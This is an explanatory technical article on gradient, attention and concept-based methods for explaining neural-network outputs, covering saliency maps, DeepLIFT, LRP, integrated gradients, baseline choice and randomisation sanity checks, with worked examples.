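# Gradient, Attention and Concept-Based Explanations of Neural Networks

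## Three ways to explain a network's output

Gradient, attention and concept-based explanations are three families of methods for explaining why a neural network gave a particular output. Gradient methods score each part of an input by how sensitive the output is to it. Attention methods examine the weights that some networks use to combine information from different positions in the input. Concept methods start from a property that people can name, such as "striped", and test whether it affects the output. Most of this work dates from after 2012, when a deep network called AlexNet beat its rivals by a wide margin in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. According to *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Bau, 2024), engineers then realised how much accuracy they could gain from models whose many internal variables nobody had designed to be understood. This made explanation after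 the fact more urgent.

### From input to output

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights that training has set, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the result on. The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations. It helps to treat them as a vector, that is, as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit in the layer. An image classifier starts from pixel values and a text classifier from a vector for each word. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and a final step turns the logits into probabilities:

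$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{j} \exp S_j}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and the sum runs over all classes.

Explanation methods usually explain a class's logit rather than its probability, because the probability also depends on the competing classes. Suppose a two-class classifier gives "zebra" a logit of 5 and "horse" a logit of 3. The probability of "zebra" is then 0.88. If the "horse" logit drops to 1, that probability rises to 0.98, although the "zebra" logit has not changed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the logit for this reason to generate images typical of a class, and also used it for saliency maps.

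The gradient is the rate at which an output changes with each number in the input. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example, a model with two inputs and the output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, whose gradient is the pair of weights $(w_1, w_2)$. If the weights are 3 and −0.5, raising $x_1$ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3, and raising $x_2$ by 0.1 lowers it by 0.05. Because the model is linear, these rates are the same for every input. A deep network is not linear, so its gradient differs from one input to the next and describes only the effect of small changes to each one.

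### One prediction, three answers

When an image classifier labels a photograph "zebra", a gradient method returns a saliency map. The map assigns each pixel a number that measures how strongly the "zebra" logit responds to small changes in that pixel.

Attention methods work only on networks with attention layers, in which each position combines information from other positions using weights that sum to one. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, built such a layer to help a translation network handle long sentences, and found that its weights also showed which source words corresponded to which translated words. The convolutional networks that Simonyan and colleagues studied have no attention layers, but vision transformers do, and an attention method applied to one produces a map over patches of the photograph.

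Concept-based methods need a concept to test. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents one such method, TCAV, in which the user defines the concept with examples. For example, given pictures of striped things, TCAV finds a "striped" direction in the network's activation space. It then reports the share of zebra photographs for which a small push in that direction would raise the "zebra" logit. This gives a single number for the whole class, but no map of which parts of an image mattered.

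The three methods can explain the same sentiment classifier very differently. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) discusses a film review containing the words "what a waste of time", which the network scored at 0.01 on a scale where 1 is positive. The attention weight is concentrated on "waste". Ranking the words by gradient gave an order that agreed only weakly with the attention ranking, with a correlation of 0.29 where 1 would mean the same order. With a concept method, an analyst might collect reviews that complain of boredom and measure whether pushing the network's activations towards theirs lowers the score. The result would describe negative reviews in general rather than rank the words in this one.

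More recent work doesn't require anyone to name the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned set, and people then try to name those features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, both applied this method to language models in the autumn of 2023. According to Anthropic's summary of the second paper, the method broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

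### Faithful and plausible explanations

When the explanations differ, how much sense each one makes to a human reader is a poor guide to choosing between them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. In its example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge acts on reasons the model never used.

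An explanation isn't necessarily faithful if it helps people work better, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights bear no relation to what the model computed. They argue that tests of faithfulness should therefore not involve human judgement, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was correct would already understand the model.

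That leaves indirect tests, each of which rests on an assumption. Some researchers assume that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is at fault. Others expect similar explanations wherever inputs and outputs are similar. The deletion test for heatmaps erases the highest-scored words and checks whether the prediction changes. It assumes that each word contributes independently of the others, which is doubtful in a deep network. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail such tests somewhere, because an explanation is always simpler than the model. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available proxies may capture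 different aspects of it.

Researchers also disagree about whether an explanation must be faithful to count as one. In the dispute over attention, for example, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation* that attention weights offer an explanation, which need not be the only one.

### Scope and intervention

A saliency map is a local explanation, since it concerns one input. Kim and colleagues give the example of two cat pictures whose saliency maps differ in how bright the ears are, which doesn't show how much ears matter to the class "cat". A TCAV score is a global explanation that describes the whole class, but it may not hold for a particular image. For example, if the score for "striped" is 0.9, the push towards stripes does not raise the logit for one zebra photograph in ten.

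Methods also differ in whether they observe a correlation or intervene by deliberately changing something to see how the output responds. Suppose we want to know how much a restaurant review classifier depends on what the reviewer wrote about the food. The easy way is to compare its average output for reviews that praise the food and reviews that criticise it. But diners who liked the food may well have liked the service too, in which case some of the difference is due to the service. *CausaLM* (2020) describes this kind of error and the remedy, a counterfactual text in which one concept changes and everything else stays the same. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) reduces the question to a causal model with only two variables, food quality and the network's output.

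Counterfactual texts are laborious to produce. For the *CEBaB* (2022) benchmark, human annotators edited real reviews to change what the reviewers said about food, service, noise or ambiance. *MCCE* (2024), which uses the collection, reports 2,299 original reviews and 15,089 texts after editing. Images can be altered more crudely. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), an early example, covered parts of a picture and recorded how the classifier's output changed. But a picture with a patch blanked out may resemble nothing in the training data, and then the output partly reflects how unusual the picture is.

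None of the three families falls cleanly on one side of this divide. Attention weights record what the network did on one occasion, but by themselves they don't show what different attention weights would have produced. A gradient describes how the output would respond to a change, but only an infinitesimal one that nobody actually makes. TCAV combines a gradient with a direction learned from correlations. Its "striped" direction comes from a classifier that learns whatever separates the striped examples from the others. If most of the striped examples also show grass, the gradient along that direction will partly measure sensitivity to grass.

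### The order of events

| Date | Work | Contribution | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | Simonyan and colleagues | Gradient saliency | Deep image classifiers |
| September 2014 | Bahdanau and colleagues | Attention weights, read as word alignments | Translation |
| November 2017 (preprint) | Kim and colleagues | Concept activation vectors | Image classifiers |
| October 2018 | Adebayo and colleagues | Randomisation tests of saliency | Image classifiers |
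| February 2019 | Jain and Wallace | Tests of attention as explanation | Text classification, question answering, inference |
| August 2019 | Wiegreffe and Pinter | Reply, with alternative tests | Text classification |
| September–October 2023 | *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*; Bricken and colleagues | Features learned without labels | Language models |

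Histories of these methods often present them as a succession, with saliency first, then attention, then concepts. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025) comes close to this account for computer vision. It begins with gradient maps, treats attention in vision transformers as a new stage, and recommends concept-based or prototype-based methods to make up for what saliency maps lack.

The dates only partly fit this. Attention was introduced nine months after gradient saliency, but its inventors wanted to improve translation. Kim and colleagues did propose concept testing in response to saliency maps, objecting that the maps are local and that users cannot choose which concepts they pick up. In their experiment, 50 online workers used saliency maps to judge whether networks relied more on an image or its caption, and they were right only 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The experiment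 covered just two saliency methods, and the researchers were proposing an alternative. Concept testing can hardly have been a response to the attention dispute, which began 15 months later, in language processing. It even came before the published randomisation tests of saliency, and Been Kim and Justin Gilmer worked on both papers.

Most of these dates mark a first use in a particular setting, and the underlying ideas are older. Simonyan and colleagues credit a similar technique to a 2010 paper on Bayesian classification. Sparse autoencoders were used in vision long before they were applied to language models. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) cites work from 2011 and 2014 that trained them directly on images and recovered features such as edges.

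### Separate communities, similar troubles

The families overlapped for so long partly because different people used them. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) write that gradient saliency dominated computer vision, while researchers in natural language processing borrowed it only occasionally. The language researchers relied more on attention maps, analysis of single neurons, and probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations to detect a property. They had their own workshop from 2018 and a track at their main conference from 2020.

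A second community formed around "mechanistic interpretability", a term Chris Olah coined in 2020 while working on image networks. He used it to distinguish the study of circuits (groups of components that together carry out a task) from saliency methods, which faced growing scepticism. This community turned to language models in 2021 and until mid-2023 shared most of its work on blogs, forums and chat servers. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that it often rediscovered methods the language researchers already had. Wiegreffe was a party to the attention dispute, so this is a participant's history, but it does not fit easily with the idea that each approach simply replaced the last. Mechanistic researchers have since returned to gradient attribution, which the new term was meant to exclude.

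In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) also hold that explaining outputs and studying internal representations began at about the same time and complement each other. But they acknowledge that since the rise of large pre-trained models, "interpretation" more often refers to work on a network's internals.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) finds that research on saliency and attention went through the same three stages: a promising demonstration in a simple setting, a test that damaged confidence in the method, and then inconclusive evaluations. Saliency researchers at first judged their maps by eye, and one paper said that no ground truth existed for a more quantitative evaluation. Adebayo and colleagues then showed that several methods produce much the same map when the network's weights are random. Later work found many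 proposed metrics unreliable, and argued that a failed randomisation test may reflect the combination of method, network and task more than the method alone. Confidence in attention fell after Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights often leave a prediction almost unchanged. Researchers have since disagreed about how to test the claim, and some report that attention explains certain language tasks better than others.

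Chaszczewicz concludes that people should treat an explanation without guarantees relevant to their task as another black box. The evidence for a general pattern is weaker than the evidence for each case, because Chaszczewicz chose the cases as illustrations and did not look for exceptions. None of the cases covers concept methods. The remaining case is explanation methods for graph networks, which process data such as molecules. Evaluations of these methods conflict too. One comparison on real-world data favoured a newer method built for graphs, while another found that the plain gradient did best.

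## Computing a saliency map from gradients

For a linear model, the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. Simonyan and colleagues extended this to deep networks by approximating the logit with a linear function that holds close to one image $x_0$:

$$S_c(x) \approx w^\top x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

The vector $w$ is the gradient. The network first runs forwards on the image to produce the logit. A backward pass then applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the logit down to the pixels, using the same backpropagation algorithm as in training. A colour pixel has three values (red, green and blue), so Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of its three gradients in absolute value:

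$$M_{ij} = \max_{k} |w_{ijk}|$$

The maps located objects fairly well, although the network was trained only on image labels. For the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, Simonyan and colleagues used each map to start a colour-based segmentation and drew a box around the result. Their top-five error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, whose system was trained on marked object positions.

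The earlier work they credited, *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), had used the gradient of the predicted probability, with the caveat that this suits classifiers whose probability is not completely flat around the input. Flatness turned out to be a serious problem for deep networks as well. The raw maps were also noisy, and taking absolute values hid whether a pixel counted for or against the class. Most later methods tried to fix one of these defects.

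### Multiplying by the input

A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to an input, not how much that input contributes to it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) illustrates the difference with a linear model of the capital that two investments will produce, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. An extra dollar in the second investment returns almost ten times as much as one in the first, so the gradient ranks the second higher. But if the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first supplies 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second only 10,000.

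Multiplying each gradient by its input gives these contributions:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, found that multiplying the gradient by the input made image maps much clearer. They interpret the product as an estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. The estimate is exact for a linear model but can be poor for a deep network. The product keeps its sign, so a map can show evidence against a class.

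If zero stands for black, the multiplication gives every black pixel a score of zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that the map for a black ball on a white background can therefore never highlight the ball. The paper adds that some of the extra sharpness may come from the image itself, since a black-and-white edge in the image can produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none.

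### Cleaner maps

Guided backpropagation came out of work on an image network without pooling layers, which in most networks shrink the image by keeping the largest value in each small region. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built such a network and wanted to see what its neurons responded to. The existing tool, the deconvolutional network from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, ran signals backwards using the recorded positions of those largest values. Without pooling there were no positions to record, and its pictures for higher layers showed no recognisable structure.

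Their fix concerns the ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Let $z$ be the number that entered a ReLU on the forward pass, and $g$ the signal that reaches it on the way back. The three methods pass on different signals:

$$\text{gradient: } g\,\mathbf{1}[z>0] \qquad \text{deconvolution: } g\,\mathbf{1}[g>0] \qquad \text{guided: } g\,\mathbf{1}[z>0]\,\mathbf{1}[g>0]$$

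The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. Guided backpropagation therefore discards every negative signal and every signal that reaches an inactive ReLU. The resulting pictures are sharp, but they are no longer the gradient of anything the network computes, and they can miss evidence against a class. Smilkov and colleagues found that the method tended to fail on images with uniform backgrounds, and it later did badly in randomisation tests.

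SmoothGrad tackles the speckle without changing the backward rule. Smilkov and colleagues added noise too faint for a person to see to an image and found that the derivative for a single pixel swung sharply, even though the network classified every version correctly. They therefore average the gradient over $n$ noisy copies:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \eta_k), \qquad \eta_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

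Smilkov and colleagues got the best maps when $\sigma$ was 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. They judged all of this by eye, including a comparison on 200 images. They also acknowledge that the scattered pixels might really affect the network's output, in which case a smoother map would be easier to read but less faithful. *AdaptGrad* (2024) later found that the method itself introduces noise, because some of the noisy copies contain values outside the valid range for an image.

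A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, so the map may look almost black when displayed unless these values are capped. Smilkov and colleagues cap them at the 99th percentile.

Grad-CAM deals with a different complaint. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for "cat" as for "dog". Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where activations still have positions in the image but respond to larger things such as parts of objects. The layer consists of several feature maps $A^k$, each a grid of activations for one learned pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each grid to get one weight per map, then adds up the weighted maps:

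$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here $Z$ is the number of positions in the grid. Taking the maximum with zero removes regions that count against the class, which often belong to another object. For AlexNet and VGG, the result is a grid of only 14 by 14 cells, which Grad-CAM enlarges to cover the image. The enlarged map can show where the cat is, but not that the stripes made the network choose "tiger cat". Guided Grad-CAM adds this detail by multiplying the enlarged map by the guided backpropagation map, so it also has that map's faults.

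An older method, CAM, gave similar maps, but only for networks with a particular final layer. Other networks had to be rebuilt and retrained, which raised VGG's classification error by about three percentage points. Grad-CAM required no changes to the network and located objects about as well. When the maps were used to draw a box around the object for the network's top prediction, the error was 56.5% for Grad-CAM, 57.2% for CAM and 61.1% for the raw gradient. However, a map scores well on localisation if it covers the object, even if the network relied on the background.

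### Dividing up the output

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) has a different aim. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted to divide the output itself among the pixels. The output neuron starts with a relevance equal to its own value. Each layer then hands its relevance down to the layer below, and the total should stay the same throughout:

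$$S_c(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}$$

Many divisions satisfy this, some of them meaningless, so the method also needs a rule for each step. The basic one gives each neuron a share in proportion to what it fed into the neuron above:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}, \quad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$$

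Suppose a neuron has relevance 6 and two inputs, which contributed 4 and −1 to its total of 3. The inputs receive relevance 8 and −2. The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps these shares from becoming very large when $z_j$ is close to zero, but some relevance is lost. The bias $b_j$, a constant that the neuron adds to its inputs, also absorbs some relevance. An alternative rule treats positive and negative contributions separately, with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that sum to one. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$, the same two inputs receive 12 and −6.

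In a network whose only non-linear functions are ReLUs, basic LRP with a negligible $\varepsilon$ equals gradient × input. Shrikumar and colleagues showed in 2016 that when relevance passes down through two layers, the activation between them appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, leaving only the input and the weights along the path. LRP can behave worse with other functions. Ancona and colleagues found that it failed with the sigmoid. The sigmoid outputs 0.5 for an input of zero, so the ratio of output to input becomes enormous near zero, and a few pixels receive most of the relevance.

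### When the gradient is zero

A function with two inputs shows why flat regions matter:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \min(1,\ x_1+x_2) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1-x_1-x_2)$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a small network that computes $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$. One can think of $x_1$ and $x_2$ as two signs of a cat, either of which is enough by itself. The output is 0 at the baseline (0,0), where neither sign is present, and 1 at (1,1), where both are. At (1,1) the sum is 2, and the function levels off once the sum reaches 1, so a small change in either input has no effect. The gradient and gradient × input are therefore both (0,0) at that point.

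Several of the refinements fail here too. Guided backpropagation returns zero because the ReLU is inactive. Basic LRP also returns zero, because the constant 1 in the last layer absorbs all the relevance. SmoothGrad does little better, since with noise of 0.2 on each input, only about one noisy copy in 5,000 falls in the region where the gradient is not zero. Covering up one input at a time also fails, because the other input keeps the output at 1.

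DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues propose, compares the input with a reference instead of measuring its slope. The network runs once on each, and every neuron records the difference $\Delta$ between its two activations. The input scores must add up to the difference in the output. For a non-linear function with one input, the Rescale rule replaces the gradient with a ratio of differences, and these ratios multiply together on the way back just as gradients do:

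$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}, \qquad R_i = m_i\,\Delta x_i$$

In the example, the ReLU's input falls from 1 at the reference to −1 at the input, and each $x_i$ accounts for half of that fall. The ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is ½ and each $x_i$ contributes −0.5 to the change in output. The last layer subtracts the ReLU's output from 1, which reverses the sign and gives each $x_i$ a contribution of 0.5.

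The Rescale rule gives all the credit for $\min(x_1,x_2)$ to the smaller input, even though both inputs are necessary. A second rule, RevealCancel, splits the credit equally. It measures the effect of the positive changes both before and after the negative ones and takes the average, then does the same for the negative changes. In one experiment, a network had to recognise artificial DNA sequences that contained both of two patterns. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes missed the importance of one pattern, and using RevealCancel in one layer corrected this. On handwritten digits, integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input, which suggests that saturation was not much of a problem there.

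### Integrated gradients and its axioms

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, doubted that experiments could settle which method was best, because a strange map may reflect a fault in the network just as easily as one in the method. They chose instead to list properties that any attribution should have:

- **Sensitivity.** If an input differs from the baseline in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must have a non-zero score.
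- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that give the same output for every input must give the same attributions.
- **Completeness.** The scores must add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

Completeness implies sensitivity, because if only one feature has changed, its score must equal the whole difference in the output. The raw gradient violates sensitivity in flat regions.

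DeepLIFT breaks implementation invariance. Consider these two networks:

$$f = \max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1) - 1 - \max(0,x_2)\big), \qquad g = \max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1-1) - \max(0,x_2)\big)$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ always give the same output, since their inner formulas differ in value only when $x_1$ is below 1, and then both outputs are zero. At (3,1), with a reference of (0,0), both give 1, but the Rescale rule assigns 1.5 and −0.5 to the inputs of $f$, and 2 and −1 to those of $g$. This happens because the ordinary chain rule gives the same gradient however a function is split into steps, whereas the version with finite differences does not. Some users may still want an explanation to depend on how the network computes its output, so the axiom better suits those who want to explain the function itself.

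Integrated gradients satisfies all three properties. It moves in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the saturation example, the line from (0,0) to (1,1) consists of the points $(t,t)$, where the function equals $\min(1,2t)$. The gradient with respect to each input is 1 until $t = ½$ and 0 afterwards, so its average is ½. Each input changes by 1, and multiplying this change by the average gradient gives a score of ½. The two scores sum to 1, which equals the change in the output. For a real network, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, though a translation network took 100 to 1,000.

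The axioms do not single out integrated gradients without further assumptions. Any path from the baseline to the input yields scores that satisfy them, but only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Averaging over several paths allows other methods, such as Shapley–Shubik, which comes from the economics of cost sharing. It switches the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over every possible order. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (1,3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, whereas Shapley–Shubik gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SmoothGrad also satisfies implementation invariance, so that axiom alone does not distinguish it from integrated gradients.

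Completeness also does not mean that each score predicts how the output would change if its feature were removed. In the saturation example, setting $x_1$ to zero changes nothing, although its score is 0.5. Setting both inputs to zero lowers the output by 1, the sum of their scores. Covering up one feature at a time gives the correct effect of each single removal but misses the effect of removing both. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they compared can be right for removals of every size unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature cannot describe how features interact.

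### What counts as absence

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both need a reference input, or baseline, and the choice of baseline can completely change the scores. For example, suppose a model detects darkness in a single pixel by computing $f(x) = 1 - x$, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and the input is black. With a black baseline, the input equals the baseline, so the pixel scores 0. With a white baseline, the pixel has changed by −1 and the gradient is −1, so it scores 1. The black ball that scored zero under gradient × input therefore also scores zero with a black baseline. With a white baseline, the ball can receive a nonzero score, but the white background always scores zero.

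The scores in the saturation example are just as sensitive to the baseline. With a baseline of (0,0.5) instead of (0,0), the inputs score about 0.33 and 0.17, so $x_1$ appears twice as important as $x_2$. A baseline of (0.5,0.5) already gives an output of 1, so both scores are zero. Each set of scores satisfies completeness because it sums to the change in output from its own baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero. They use a black image for pictures and a vector of zeros for each word of a text. An output near zero is not enough by itself, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that its "elephant" score was zero. If that picture were the baseline, the attributions might reflect the microscope. An image of random noise also contains no objects and could serve as a baseline, but they preferred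 black partly because it may make edges look cleaner.

The natural baseline may be quite different for other data. In their DNA experiments, Shrikumar and colleagues used the average frequency of each letter, or averaged the results over shuffled copies of the sequence. They suggest that users decide what they want to measure differences against. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats the baseline as a setting with hidden assumptions about what it means for information to be missing. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) point to evidence that the baseline can strongly affect the quality of the scores.

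Averaging over many baselines doesn't remove the problem. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that integrated gradients with a black baseline underestimates dark pixels, while expected gradients, which draws its baselines at random from the data, overestimates the background. It proposes drawing baselines from the neighbourhood of the input. This makes the comparison more realistic, but the scores then explain how an image differs from similar images rather than from an empty one.

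### Cost and current use

The table compares the computation needed to explain one output for one input. The scores are for the saturation example at (1,1), with a baseline of (0,0) for methods that need one.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Scores | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | Differentiable model |
| Gradient × input | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | Differentiable model |
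| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | ReLUs |
| LRP, basic rule | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | A rule for each type of layer |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 2, including the reference | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | A reference and a rule for each type of layer |
| SmoothGrad | About 50 | About 50 | Close to 0 | Differentiable model and a noise level |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1, partial | Not applicable | Convolutional layer |
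| Integrated gradients | Usually 20–300 | Usually 20–300 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Differentiable model and a baseline |

The main practical advantage of gradient methods is that the number of passes through the network does not grow directly with the number of pixels. Covering one pixel at a time in a 100-by-100 image takes 10,000 forward passes, and Ancona and colleagues mention a more elaborate version that can take hours per image. Gradient methods also work on an already trained network, without changing it or collecting new labels. They do need access to the network's weights, so someone who can see only a model's answers cannot use them.

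Attributions that take little compute can expose faults in a network. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, and noticed that atoms with different neighbours got identical scores. This happened because the architecture was flawed and did not fully combine information about atoms with information about the bonds between them. In a network that sorted questions by the type of answer required, they found that the word "charles" pushed the prediction towards the yes/no type.

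Whether a method remains useful depends largely on what it assumes about the network. Guided backpropagation relies on ReLUs, and many current language models use other activation functions. DeepLIFT has problems when a network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, as attention layers and LSTMs (an older type of language network) do. Ancona and colleagues found that its scores then no longer add up correctly, and that it gave no meaningful results on an LSTM. LRP needs special rules for attention layers, which researchers have since developed. Gradient × input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients can run on a transformer without changes, but they use the gradient with respect to the vectors that represent words, because words themselves are not continuous quantities.

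In 2025 and 2026, Grad-CAM is still common for convolutional image classifiers, especially in medical imaging, and integrated gradients is still common for text classifiers and models of tabular data. Researchers use the raw gradient and guided backpropagation mostly for comparison. In language models, the biggest change is that researchers now differentiate with respect to internal activations as well as inputs. Those who study a model's internals often multiply the gradient at an activation by a proposed change in that activation, which estimates the effect of the change without running the model again. They can screen thousands of components this way and then test the most promising ones by intervention. TCAV also uses gradients at internal activations, and other methods use gradients with respect to attention weights.

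## Testing whether gradient saliency reflects the model

SmoothGrad's developers judged saliency maps by eye. This is risky with photographs, because a map that traces an object's outline looks sensible whether or not the network used that outline. Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an ordinary edge detector, which involves no network, and found some of them strikingly similar. They therefore proposed a check that does not require knowing what the correct map looks like. If a map reflects what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map.

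### Random weights and random labels

The parameter randomisation test replaces trained weights with random numbers. The cascading form randomises layers cumulatively from the output down to the input, while the independent form randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact. Adebayo and colleagues computed a saliency map at each step and compared it with the trained network's map for the same image.

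In the label randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right, which it could do only by memorising them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanation is the same for a network trained on these as for one trained on the correct diagnoses, it can't have shown how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

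They ran the parameter test on Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, and randomised its parameters in 17 stages. They ran both tests on a small convolutional network and a fully connected network, using MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (items of clothing).

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps using four measures. Two were rank correlations, which equal 1 if two maps rank the pixels by score in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. One used the signed scores and the other their absolute values. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. To check the scale, they also compared gradient maps for 50 ImageNet images with pure noise. All four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

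The gradient maps changed substantially in both tests, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the raw gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed however much of the network was random. For a network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps whether the weights were trained or completely random. In the label test, the guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

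A very small network shows how a map can contain edges without any learning. Suppose the network slides a 3-by-3 filter $w$ over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Away from the border, the gradient of the output $\ell$ at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions with an active ReLU and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform region, all the nearby ReLUs are in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, some are active and others are not, and the gradient changes. The edges can therefore show up even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but they did not prove it.

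### Why integrated gradients looks unchanged

Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. In the Inception v3 test, the bird was still visible in the maps after several stages of randomisation, and SSIM and absolute rank correlation also showed that the maps were still similar to the originals. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

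Both observations follow from the formula. Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, and randomizing the weights changes only the gradient. Suppose the baseline is black, one pixel has a brightness of 0.9 and another has a brightness of 0.1. If the average gradients are equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, the dim pixel's score never exceeds 0.1 in absolute value, but the bright pixel's score does about 89% of the time. The bright parts of the image will therefore nearly always stand out in a heatmap of absolute values. But each score is as likely to be negative as positive, so the order of the signed scores is unrelated to the original order. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this more generally by multiplying an image by random vectors instead of gradients. The structure of the image dominated the product, especially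 when most of the image's pixels were zero.

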